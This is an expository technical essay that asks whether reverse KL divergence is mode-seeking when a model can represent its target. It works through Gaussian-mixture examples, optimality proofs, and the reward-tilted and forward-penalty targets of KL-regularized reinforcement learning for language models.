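# Is Reverse KL Mode-Seeking When the Model Can Represent Its Target?

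## The two directions of KL divergence and the claim about modes

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and machine learning uses it to train models to imitate a distribution, such as a collection of images or the answers of another model. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the value, so anyone who trains a model this way has to choose a direction. According to a well-known rule of thumb, a model trained with forward KL spreads over everything in its target ("mass-covering"), while one trained with reverse KL concentrates on a few high-probability regions and leaves out the others ("mode-seeking").

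Reinforcement learning, a late stage of language model training, usually amounts to minimizing a reverse KL divergence, and models often give less varied answers after it. The rule could explain this loss of variety, but its best-known examples use a model too simple to match its target, and it is far from clear that a large language model is limited in the same way.

### Two averages of one ratio

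Let p be the target distribution, meaning the distribution that training tries to make the model match, and let q be the model. Amos (2026), in *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions*, defines the two directions as follows:

forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

Both are averages of a log-ratio of probabilities. Forward KL averages over samples from the target, reverse KL over samples from the model. Neither can be negative, and both equal zero when q and p are the same. (For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum. The logarithms here are natural ones.)

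Forward and reverse KL treat zero probabilities differently because forward KL averages over samples from the target p, while reverse KL averages over samples from the model q. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the target gives A and B probability one half each and C zero. If the model always answers A, its forward KL is infinite, because half of the target's samples are B, where the ratio p/q divides by zero. Its reverse KL is only ln 2, about 0.69, because all of the model's samples are A, where its probability is twice the target's, and B has zero weight in the sum. If the model instead gives each answer probability one third, its forward KL is only ln 1.5, about 0.41. C has no weight in the target, so the probability the model puts on C matters only because it leaves less for A and B. Its reverse KL is infinite, because the model sometimes answers C and the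 target never does.

Real models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but the asymmetry appears gradually as the probability shrinks. If the model that favors A gives B a probability of one in a thousand, forward KL is about 2.8 and reverse KL is about 0.69. At one in a million, forward KL is 6.2 and reverse KL is still 0.69 to two decimals. As B's probability approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL levels off at this fairly modest value.

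### One Gaussian and two peaks

A mode is a region of high probability, which textbooks draw as a bump on a curve. For a language model, a mode is a group of similar responses, such as all those that reach the same answer or use the same solution method.

Suppose the target is an equal mix of two Gaussians with means −3 and 3, each with variance 1. Its density has two bumps and is close to zero between them. The model is a single Gaussian whose mean and variance can both be trained freely. In *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019) give the general solution for forward KL, which is that the best Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the target. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the variance of each bump and 9 from the squared distance between each bump's center and 0. This Gaussian peaks at 0, where its density is about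 28 times the target's.

Reverse KL has no equally simple formula in this case, but computing its value for two candidates is enough to show which kind of fit it favors.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), stretched across both bumps | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1), on the right-hand bump | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Narrowing the stretched Gaussian helps a little, but the best one centered at 0 still has a reverse KL of about 0.84. So the minimum lies very near N(3, 1) or its mirror image N(−3, 1), and which of the two a training run ends on depends on where it started. The reverse KL of N(3, 1) is about 0.69, which is ln 2 as in the example with three answers, because nearly every sample lands on the right-hand bump, where the target has the same shape at half the height.

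The reverse KL from dropping a bump hardly depends on where that bump is. If it moves from −3 to −300, the reverse KL of N(3, 1) stays at ln 2, while the forward KL grows with the square of the distance. For well-separated bumps, the reverse KL is minus the logarithm of the share of the target's probability in the bumps the model covers. Dropping a bump that holds a tenth of the probability would therefore give a reverse KL of only 0.11.

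The 0.69 is still above zero because a single Gaussian has only one peak, whatever its mean and variance. A model that could form two bumps would bring both divergences down to zero, without having to choose between missing a bump and spreading probability across the gap. The whole contrast in the table therefore depends on the model being limited to one peak.

### Where the vocabulary came from

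The terms come from approximate inference, which replaces a complicated distribution with a simpler one to make calculations feasible. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, fitted a single scaled Gaussian to a mixture of two, one tall and narrow, the other short and wide. He used a family of divergences indexed by α, where α = 0 gives reverse KL and α = 1 gives forward KL. When α was a large negative number, the best fit represented only one mode, the one with the most total probability rather than the tallest. When α was large and positive, the fit tended to cover the entire mixture. Minka called the first tendency mode-seeking. He also called the divergences with α ≤ 0, including reverse KL, zero-forcing, because a zero in p forces a zero in q. He took the names "exclusive" for the reverse side and "inclusive" for the forward side from Frey and colleagues (2000).

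Another of Minka's examples, with two binary variables, shows the role of the restriction more clearly. The variables are always equal, both being 1 with probability 3/4 and both 0 with probability 1/4. The model has to treat them as independent, so it cannot represent this target, and the two directions of KL lead to different errors. Minimizing forward KL gives each variable the correct probabilities on its own but puts 3/8 of the joint probability on unequal pairs, which never occur. Minimizing reverse KL excludes those pairs and puts all the probability on "both 1", which misses the other quarter of the target. Minka states the restriction explicitly, saying the approximation is "required to come from a simple predefined family". He concludes that no divergence is better in itself, because the choice depends on which properties of p one wants to preserve.

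Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook and Kevin Murphy's 2012 textbook then made fitting a single Gaussian to a two-peaked target the standard illustration. The Wikipedia article *Information projection*, which lists Murphy's book as a reference, gives the familiar account that reverse KL underestimates the target's spread and concentrates on one mode. More recent material usually calls the opposite tendency "mass-covering". For example, *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of course slides from LMU Munich, presents both labels as consequences of KL's asymmetry and states the restriction to a Gaussian in a figure caption.

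Specialists mostly mention the condition. Zhang and colleagues link the poor behavior of forward KL to an "under-powered" model, one that cannot closely approximate its target. Amos writes that the two directions can favor different solutions "when the model family is not expressive enough". Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, describes the contrast between finding the mode and finding the support (the region where the target has any probability at all) as a popular intuition drawn from pictures of this sort. But the claim spreads most easily to other fields without the condition.

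### How the phrase reached reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model in training is a policy, π, which for a language model means a distribution over responses y to a prompt. A reward R(y) scores each response. The score may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check that gives 1 to a response it accepts and 0 to any other, which researchers call a verifiable reward. Chasing reward alone could pull the policy away from sensible text, so the usual objective also charges it for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write it as

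maximize E[R(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average runs over the policy's own responses and β, the regularization strength, sets the weight of the penalty against the reward. With a large β the policy stays close to the reference. Some groups set β to zero and do without the penalty altogether. Computing the penalty is easy in practice: one samples responses from the policy and averages the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to them.

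Such training can make a model's responses less diverse. Given the same mathematics problem fifty times, the starting model may try four methods, some of them badly, while the trained model uses one method nearly every time and gets it right more often. Researchers often track this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Suppose an erratic model solves each of a hundred problems in 30% of its attempts, and a specialist always solves forty of them and never the other sixty. With one attempt per problem, the specialist scores 40% and the erratic model 30%. With ten attempts, the erratic model reaches about 97% and the specialist stays at 40%. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found a milder form of this pattern. The starting models in those studies could already produce the solutions given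 enough samples, and the trained models often gained less from extra attempts. This can hurt in theorem proving, where a hard theorem may require a rare line of proof.

Maximizing the full objective, including the penalty KL(π‖π_ref), is the same as minimizing the reverse KL between the policy and the reward-tilted target, a distribution that combines the reference policy with the reward. Kruszewski and colleagues credit this derivation to Korbak and colleagues (2022). The penalty is also a reverse KL, but the argument about modes concerns the one between the policy and the target. Kruszewski and colleagues cite Bishop for the statement that reverse KL is mode-seeking and conclude, "This explains why RLVR models become accurate but less diverse." (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In their account, reverse KL penalizes a policy for putting probability where the target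 has little, but barely penalizes it for missing whole modes.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2026) goes through the same algebra and calls mode-seeking "a structural property of reverse KL". But he uses the property to explain why reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier knowledge than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example responses and minimizes a forward KL. Lambert argues that a pretrained model has many modes, and that training with reverse KL can shift one of them toward the new task and leave the old ones in place. He says the opposite intuition, that reverse KL would collapse onto one rewarded mode and abandon the rest, "assumes a unimodal policy".

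One text therefore attributes lost breadth to mode-seeking, while another attributes preserved breadth to it. These claims do not directly contradict each other, because breadth across tasks differs from variety among responses to a single prompt. But since mode-seeking can be used to explain either outcome, an adequate explanation must also specify what the policy can represent and what it is being steered toward.

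GX-Chen and colleagues argue that one cannot infer a model's diversity from the direction of the KL divergence. They write that the textbook intuitions "hold if the variational family is not sufficiently expressive," where the variational family is the set of distributions the model can represent. They cite Bishop and Murphy for this condition. The other side of the dispute cites one of the same textbooks for the intuitions themselves.

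### Three questions inside one phrase

The claim "Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so the model lost its diversity" combines three separate questions, and a problem with any of them could explain why a model is narrow at the end of training.

**Can the family represent the target?** The single Gaussian cannot, so even its best fit must misrepresent part of the target. An expressive family contains the target or comes very close to it, so it can avoid this compromise, and exact theory about optima is the relevant evidence. That theory cannot establish whether a given language model counts as expressive. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate the flexible case with a categorical distribution, which has a free parameter for every outcome, and they name foundation models as another example. The flexibility of foundation models is an assumption, though it may well be a good one, because the policy normally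 starts as a copy of the reference and so can represent the distribution that the reward then reweights. But a language model has one set of weights for all prompts and responses, and only measurement can settle whether those weights can represent the right reweighting everywhere at once.

**Does training reach the optimum?** Training may fail to find a good solution even when one exists. This is a particular concern with reverse KL because, in practice, the samples come from the current policy, and training cannot reinforce a mode that never appears in them. The relevant evidence includes theory about gradients, simulations, and experiments that hold the target fixed and switch the direction of the KL. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network with reverse KL on a ring of seven Gaussians and recovered all seven, but they added noise that shrank over the course of training so that the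 model could detect distant modes. Part of Kruszewski and colleagues' case also concerns training. They observe that the reward comes to dominate the gradient as β shrinks, and they expect diversity to suffer "even if the diversity of responses is well-captured by the target". A proof about the optimum would not refute this claim, because it is about the path of training.

**What is the target?** If the target has only one substantial mode, a policy that matches it perfectly will be narrow whichever direction of KL is used. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common choices of reward and β produce such targets. Evidence for this would be algebra on the reward, the reference policy and β, followed by experiments that change the target and keep the direction. Kruszewski and colleagues view the target more favorably. With verifiable rewards and a small β, it comes close to the filtered reference,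 which is the reference policy with incorrect responses removed and the rest rescaled. They regard that as preserving all the diversity the starting model had among its correct answers. Much of the disagreement is about the word "diverse". If the reference policy gives one correct answer fifteen times the probability of another, the filtered reference keeps that ratio. By the standard of Kruszewski and colleagues, no diversity has been lost. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability, so this target does not meet their definition.

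Some experiments that seem to test the direction of the KL divergence also change the target. The obvious way to try forward KL in reinforcement learning is to replace the penalty KL(π‖π_ref) with KL(π_ref‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this swap yields a different family of optimal policies. It also does not make training minimize a forward KL toward any fixed target. If diversity improves after the swap, the direction of the divergence is only one possible cause.

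## Theory: a fixed target that the model can match

When the target p is fixed, swapping the direction of the KL divergence changes only the training loss. If the model can match p exactly, the best solution is p in either direction.

### One optimum for both directions

The proof takes a few lines. Start with reverse KL and add p(x) − q(x) to the term for each outcome x. Both distributions sum to one, so the additions cancel and the total stays the same:

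KL(q‖p) = Σ [ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p(x) ) + p(x) − q(x) ]

Amos uses this rewriting to avoid rounding errors when the two distributions are nearly equal. It also makes the proof easy, because no bracket can be negative. When q(x) is positive, the bracket equals q(x) · (r − 1 − ln r), with r = p(x)/q(x). Since ln r is less than r − 1 except at r = 1, where they are equal, the bracket is zero only if p(x) = q(x). When q(x) is zero, the bracket equals p(x). The sum can therefore be zero only if the two distributions agree on every outcome. Exchanging p and q proves the same for forward KL.

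If the family contains p, then p is thus the only optimum, whichever direction of KL training uses and however many modes p has. Many settings of a network's weights may produce that one distribution. *SelecTKD* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training a small language model to imitate a larger one, makes the same point about "skewed" KL divergences, which blend the two distributions before comparing them. Training may proceed differently under each variant, but the variants share a fixed point.

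How can this be squared with the idea that reverse KL pulls a model toward a peak? Part of it does. Reverse KL splits into two pieces:

KL(q‖p) = −Σ q(x) · ln p(x) − H(q)

H(q) is the model's entropy, which measures how spread out the model is. The first piece alone is smallest when the model always gives the target's most probable answer. Suppose the target gives A, B and C probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that always answers A has a first piece of 0.69 and an entropy of zero, so its reverse KL is 0.69. A model that matches the target has a first piece of 1.03 and an entropy of 1.03, so its reverse KL is zero. *Explorative Modeling* (2026) contains a similar proof for a method of training generative models. Without an entropy term, the method's reverse objective drives the model toward a single point. With the term restored, and in the limit of many candidate draws, the minimum is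 the target, apart from some smoothing. Leaving out the entropy therefore produces a loss that is no longer reverse KL and that collapses even a fully flexible model.

### When the divergences are finite

In the earlier example with three answers, a misplaced zero made each divergence infinite. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that forward KL is finite only if q is positive wherever p is, and reverse KL only if p is positive wherever q is. A perfect match satisfies both conditions, but an almost perfect match may not. Language models, for example, normally give every possible string at least a tiny probability, so reverse KL is infinite if the target gives any of those strings zero probability.

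The filtered reference gives every incorrect response zero probability, so any policy that gives every response some probability has an infinite reverse KL to it, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a policy copies the filtered reference except that one response in a billion is wrong. Its forward KL is about a billionth, but its reverse KL is infinite. Whether a family "comes very close" to its target can therefore depend on the direction of the KL. The reward-tilted target with β above zero avoids this problem because it keeps some probability on every response the reference can give.

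### The demonstration with a flexible model

GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate the shared optimum by fitting two kinds of model, a Gaussian and a categorical distribution, to targets with several peaks. The Gaussian shows the textbook contrast between forward and reverse KL after 600 training steps. The categorical distribution reproduces all the peaks under both directions by step 400.

A categorical distribution can raise one peak without changing another, except that its probabilities must sum to one, as the target's must too. The demonstration therefore isolates the role of the distribution family very cleanly. But it is also very small, and although training found the optimum easily there, that does not guarantee the same for a model that learns from samples of long text.

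In some applications the restriction is deliberate. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from recorded data, where the best policy has a known formula and one can fit a model to it with either direction of KL. Some methods in that field use a Gaussian policy because it is fast to run, but it is less expressive than diffusion and flow models, so the textbook picture applies directly.

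### What a near miss can leave out

No real training run ends with a reverse KL of exactly zero, so the penalty for a small omission matters as much as the location of the optimum. The penalty given earlier for dropping a well-separated bump is a lower bound on the penalty for dropping any region. Suppose the target assigns probability m to some region and the model never produces anything from it.

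Group all outcomes into two sets, those inside the region and those outside. The target gives the sets probabilities m and 1 − m, while the model gives them 0 and 1. The reverse KL between these two-outcome distributions is 1 · ln(1/(1 − m)), or −ln(1 − m). Going back to the individual outcomes can only add to this. To see why, let p′ be the target with the region removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. Outside the region p equals (1 − m) · p′, and therefore

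KL(q‖p) = −ln(1 − m) + KL(q‖p′)

The last term cannot be negative, and it is zero when the model fits the remaining part perfectly. So −ln(1 − m) is the lowest reverse KL a model can have if it omits the region. Forward KL is infinite for every such model.

The comparison is more informative if the model still samples from the region occasionally. The right-hand column below is for a model that assigns the region a thousandth of the probability that the target does and otherwise has the target's shape.

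| Share m of the region | Reverse KL, region dropped entirely | Forward KL, region cut to a thousandth of its share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.059 |

Reverse KL increases very little when a model loses a small mode. Forward KL is infinite if the model gives the mode exactly zero probability, but it also increases fairly little if the probability is merely tiny. For a mode with 1% of the probability, forward KL would reach 0.69 only if the model cut the mode's probability by a factor of roughly 10³⁰. A softmax model can therefore make a mode practically impossible to sample long before forward KL becomes large.

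*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, derives the same penalty for a student model that may copy only one of several non-overlapping components of a teacher's distribution. The paper's claim that reverse KL "never penalizes the absence of uncovered modes" is therefore too strong, since this penalty is zero only when nothing is missing. The penalty depends on the total share of the distribution left out, regardless of how many modes make up that share or how different they are from the rest.

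A model can be close to its target in reverse KL and still have collapsed as measured by pass@k at large k. Suppose the target uses one common solution method 90% of the time and twenty rare ones 0.5% of the time each. A model that drops all twenty rare methods has a reverse KL of only 0.105, but it retains just one method out of 21. If a problem can be solved only by one particular rare method, 200 samples from the target would solve it about 63% of the time, while 200 samples from the model would never solve it.

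The equation also covers families that can't quite match the target. In such a family, a model that covers every mode may have to fit each of them a little worse. Dropping a region that holds a share m of the target lowers reverse KL if it improves the fit elsewhere by more than −ln(1 − m). For a 1% mode, an improvement of just over 0.01 is enough. If the family contains any model with reverse KL equal to D, the optimum can leave out at most a share 1 − e^(−D) of the target. That limit is 1% for D = 0.01 and about 10% for D = 0.1, but at D = 5 it is over 99%, too high to be useful.

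A KL of 5 can come from small errors on each token, because the KL between two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected next-token divergences. In a response of 500 tokens, an average discrepancy of 0.01 per token adds up to 5. An improvement of 0.01 over the whole response, enough to offset the KL added by dropping a 1% mode, is only 0.00002 per token. This doesn't show that language models drop modes to gain accuracy elsewhere, since dropping a mode might free no useful capacity. But it does mean that a model must be able to match its target very closely before the theorem about exact matches gives much reassurance about rare modes.

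### Is a language model an expressive family?

The case that a language model can match its target starts with how the model produces text. At each step it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the softmax function turns the scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a response is the product of these next-token probabilities. If one solution method begins with "Let" and another with "Suppose", the model can give each half the probability at the first token and continue sensibly after either. Unlike a single Gaussian, which can't fit two separate peaks, the model can cover both methods without putting probability on a meaningless average of them.

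If every possible context had its own freely adjustable scores, the model could represent any target that gives every token a positive probability. But a real network shares its weights across prompts, so adjusting them to set the right balance between two methods for one prompt also affects the balance for every other. GX-Chen and colleagues analyze a single distribution "for brevity" and note that the problem has the same form when there is a prompt. The objective does have the same form, but the model must then match the targets for all prompts with one set of weights.

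A large size gap between student and teacher can make the target harder to match. Huang and colleagues train students of about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters on teachers of 7 to 9 billion, and they argue that forcing a student to imitate everything across a large gap can hurt it. Their students may therefore be unable to reach the shared fixed point they describe. They also train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank correction to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a correction of rank 16 has 131,072 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A policy in reinforcement learning is normally the same size as its reference, so it has no size gap, but low-rank updates still restrict how its weights can change.

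Another limit is hard to remove by adding parameters. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved that some distributions over strings are easy to score but have no compact autoregressive form. An autoregressive model generates each symbol from the ones before it, and it is compact if its parameters and running time grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the string. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which most computer scientists believe. Roughly, this means that no program that is compact in this sense can solve every instance of certain hard search problems.

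In Lin and colleagues' example, a valid string consists of a logical formula followed by an assignment of true and false values that satisfies it, and each valid string of length n has weight (1/3)^(n+1). Scoring a string is easy because it only requires checking the assignment. But to generate a string one symbol at a time, a model must know after reading the formula which first values can still lead to a satisfying assignment. Knowing this for every formula would amount to solving satisfiability, a standard hard problem. They also prove that for some distributions, no compact model can get all the nonzero next-symbol probabilities right even to within a constant factor, and that this remains true for a target that gives every string some probability.

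The example also applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose the reference policy writes 0, writes 1 or stops at each step, each with probability one third, so every string of length n has probability (1/3)^(n+1). Suppose also that an automatic check accepts only strings that encode a formula together with an assignment that satisfies it. The filtered reference is then the distribution from the proof, rescaled to sum to one. So a trivial reference and an easy check can together define a target that no compact autoregressive model can represent, even though such a model can represent the reference. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference may therefore be unable to represent the filtered version. Dymetman goes further and treats it as typical in practice that the policy family doesn't contain the filtered reference.

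That may well be right, but the theorem alone cannot establish it. The theorem concerns the worst case as strings grow longer, and it does not give the best compact model's remaining KL divergence. That divergence is an average, so a few hopeless prefixes with tiny probability would hardly affect it. Lin and colleagues also leave open whether the problem affects most sets of strings that are easy to check or only specially constructed ones.

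They did find some evidence on ordinary text. They multiplied a trained language model's probabilities by the exponential of a learned score, the same form as the reward-tilted target. This slightly improved the fit to held-out text in every setting they tried, with two network architectures and three datasets, so a simple reweighting could capture something the trained models had not. The experiment does not show whether another autoregressive model of similar size could have captured it too.

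Lin and colleagues show that autoregressive models become much more powerful if they can first generate hidden text that does not count as part of the output. In their construction, the hidden text comes before the entire string, whereas a language model that reasons before answering does so after receiving its prompt. Reasoning gives the model more computation, but under the same assumption, a polynomial amount still cannot solve every satisfiability prompt.

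Most training prompts are probably much easier than that. If the reference answers a question correctly one time in ten, sampling from it until the check accepts a response gives an exact sample from the filtered reference, after ten attempts on average. A policy that could make several attempts within its reasoning, and check them reliably, could come close to the same distribution over final answers. But the KL divergence in reinforcement learning compares distributions over whole responses, and those would still differ, so the policy could cover every correct answer without matching its target.

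## Theory: the target that KL-regularized reinforcement learning sets

In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, developers set the target distribution indirectly by choosing a reward R, a reference policy π_ref and a regularization strength β. The target is the distribution that the policy would match at the optimum, and its shape follows from a short derivation.

### From a penalized reward to a target distribution

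The usual objective is the average reward minus β times KL(π‖π_ref). Both parts are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · ( R(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) )

Since R(y) equals β · ln exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) ) )

This would be a reverse KL if the products π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) summed to one. Let Z be their actual sum, and let G(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z. Replacing each product with Z · G(y) splits off a constant:

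J(π) = −β · KL(π‖G) + β · ln Z

Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals G. So for any β above zero, the objective has exactly one optimum, the reward-tilted target G. Every other policy falls short of the best possible value by β times its reverse KL to G. If the policy family does not contain G, the best available policy is therefore the one with the smallest reverse KL to G, and the textbook concerns about restricted families apply.

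Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved this equivalence in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), three years before the current dispute. They remark that Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimal policy in 2019 without deriving it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) repeats the proof and calls G the "reward-tilted distribution". GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same identity and add an analysis of G's shape.

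The identity describes the objective as written. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that PPO and GRPO, two common training algorithms, optimize surrogates that only approximate this objective.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for G as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence, and G as the posterior. They recommend treating the choice of a target and its approximation as separate problems, since either can go wrong without the other. The objective above, however, sets the target only implicitly, through the reward and β. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues object that β has no clear meaning in this objective, and that a reward computed one text at a time cannot encode a requirement on the whole distribution, such as that half of all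 generated texts mention women.

### The odds between two responses

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for a language model. But Z cancels when one compares two responses, and GX-Chen and colleagues build their theory on the resulting formula:

ln( G(y₁) / G(y₂) ) = ln( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

The log-odds between two responses in the target equal their log-odds in the reference plus their reward gap divided by β. The same formula holds for whole modes, using each mode's total probability, if all responses within a mode earn the same reward.

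Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability. Their odds in the target are then exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β), which grow exponentially with the reward gap. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 produces odds of e^100 to 1, or about 2.7 × 10^43 to 1, so in practice the lower-reward response would never be sampled. The odds depend only on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Whether a β of 0.001 is small therefore depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

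If the rewards are equal instead, the last term is zero and the odds in the target match those in the reference for any β. Correct answers normally have equal rewards when the reward is verifiable. Lowering β then removes incorrect responses but doesn't make a correct response that the reference rarely gives more likely relative to other correct ones. GX-Chen and colleagues cite an earlier special case by Dang and colleagues (2025), with several equally good options and one bad one. The optimal policy kept the good options in the same proportions as the reference.

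When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the two terms can pull in opposite directions, and they cancel at one value of β:

β = ( R(y₂) − R(y₁) ) / ( ln π_ref(y₁) − ln π_ref(y₂) )

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outcomes and two high-reward modes. The reference log-probability was about −4.05 for the mode with reward 0.75 and about −5.95 for the mode with reward 1.0. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132, and the trained policy switched from favoring the lower-reward mode to favoring the higher-reward one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The odds are only about 1.3 to 1 for the lower-reward mode at β = 0.15 and 1.8 to 1 for the higher-reward mode at β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, they are about ten billion to one for the higher-reward mode.

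Raising β to fix this has a drawback. In another of the paper's simulations, where all outcomes had equal reference probability, a high β spread the policy more evenly over the high-reward outcomes but also left more probability on low-reward ones.

### A forward penalty sets a different target

Wang and colleagues (2023), among others, have replaced KL(π‖π_ref) with KL(π_ref‖π), in the hope that the forward direction would cover more modes. The new objective is

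J_fwd(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · KL(π_ref‖π)

To find its optimum, consider adding a tiny amount of probability to one response. Per unit added, the average reward rises by R(y), and the penalty term improves by β · π_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum the sum of the two must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving some probability from one response to another would raise the objective. Let Λ be that common value. Then R(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, and solving for π(y) gives

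G_fwd(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

Λ has to exceed the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative. The sum of the probabilities grows without limit as Λ falls toward that reward and shrinks toward zero as Λ grows, so exactly one value of Λ makes them sum to one. That value has no simple formula in general, but it is easy to compute numerically when the list of responses is short.

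Rewards therefore enter G exponentially and G_fwd only through a reciprocal. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives a general rule that covers both. For a broad class of penalties, the optimum is the reference probability multiplied by an increasing function of the reward, and the penalty determines that function. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) works out a separate solution for each direction of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues found a formula similar to the forward solution in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020), a study of the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose search approximately solves a regularized problem of this kind.

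The reciprocal preserves modes better than the exponential does. Λ can exceed the highest reward by at most β, so a response whose reward is d below the maximum keeps at least β/(d + β) of its reference probability. For d = 0.1 and β = 0.001, that is about 1%. Under the reverse penalty, the response's odds against a maximum-reward response with the same reference probability are e^−100.

As mentioned earlier, maximizing J_fwd does not minimize a forward KL to any fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose there were a fixed distribution h such that maximizing J_fwd amounted to minimizing KL(h‖π). The gain from adding a little probability to a response would then have to be proportional to h(y)/π(y), apart from a constant shared by all responses. The actual gain is R(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y). Setting the two equal and solving for h gives, for some constant c,

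h(y) ∝ β · π_ref(y) + ( R(y) + c ) · π(y)

The right-hand side contains the policy because the penalty averages over samples from the reference, while the reward still averages over samples from the policy. As a result, h would have to change at every step of training. It could stay fixed only if every response had the same reward, which would make training pointless.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a gradient formula with the same mixture, using a recent copy of the policy as the reference. Each sampled response x gets the weight w(x)·R(x) + β, where w(x) is the current policy's probability of x divided by the reference's. If the reward is zero everywhere, every weight is β and training just imitates the reference's samples, which does minimize a forward KL. With any other reward, the weights change as the policy changes.

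J_fwd still has a definite optimum, which a sufficiently expressive policy could match, but that optimum is G_fwd, not G. Changing only the direction of the divergence would mean keeping G as the target and minimizing KL(G‖π), which amounts to fine-tuning on samples from G. GX-Chen and colleagues note that drawing exact samples from G is usually impractical, but that some methods approximate this fine-tuning by filtering the model's responses for high reward and training the model to imitate those that remain.

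### Three answers under both penalties

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference gives A with probability 0.60, B with probability 0.04 and C with probability 0.36. A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, C is wrong and earns 0, and β is 0.1.

The reverse penalty multiplies the reference probabilities of A and B by e^10, about 22,000, and that of C by 1. After rescaling, A has 93.7% of the probability, B has 6.2%, and C has about one part in 39,000. Under the forward penalty, Λ is about 1.066, which gives 90.6% for A, 6.0% for B and 3.4% for C. Both targets keep the reference's 15 to 1 ratio of A to B. The forward penalty spreads probability more widely, but the extra goes to C, the wrong answer.

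Now suppose the check rewards B slightly more than A, so that A's reward is 0.9. The table shows each answer's share in the two targets.

| β | Reverse penalty: A | Reverse penalty: B | Forward penalty: A | Forward penalty: B | Forward penalty: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 15.3% | 54.7% | 41.7% | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 67.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.07% | 99.9% | 6.0% | 93.7% | 0.4% |
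| 0.001 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.04% |

(C never has more than 0.01% under the reverse penalty.)

The preferred answer changes from A to B at β ≈ 0.037 under the reverse penalty and at β ≈ 0.087 under the forward one. Between those values, the two penalties steer policies toward opposite answers even when the reward, reference and β are the same. A comparison of the policies' diversity could come out either way depending on β. At β = 0.1, the forward penalty's target is split more evenly between A and B than the reverse penalty's. At β = 0.05, the two targets are about equally uneven but favor opposite answers.

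At β = 0.001, both targets put almost all their probability on B. The forward penalty leaves A with 0.6%, which still matters for pass@k because 200 samples would include A about 70% of the time. But few people would call such a distribution diverse.

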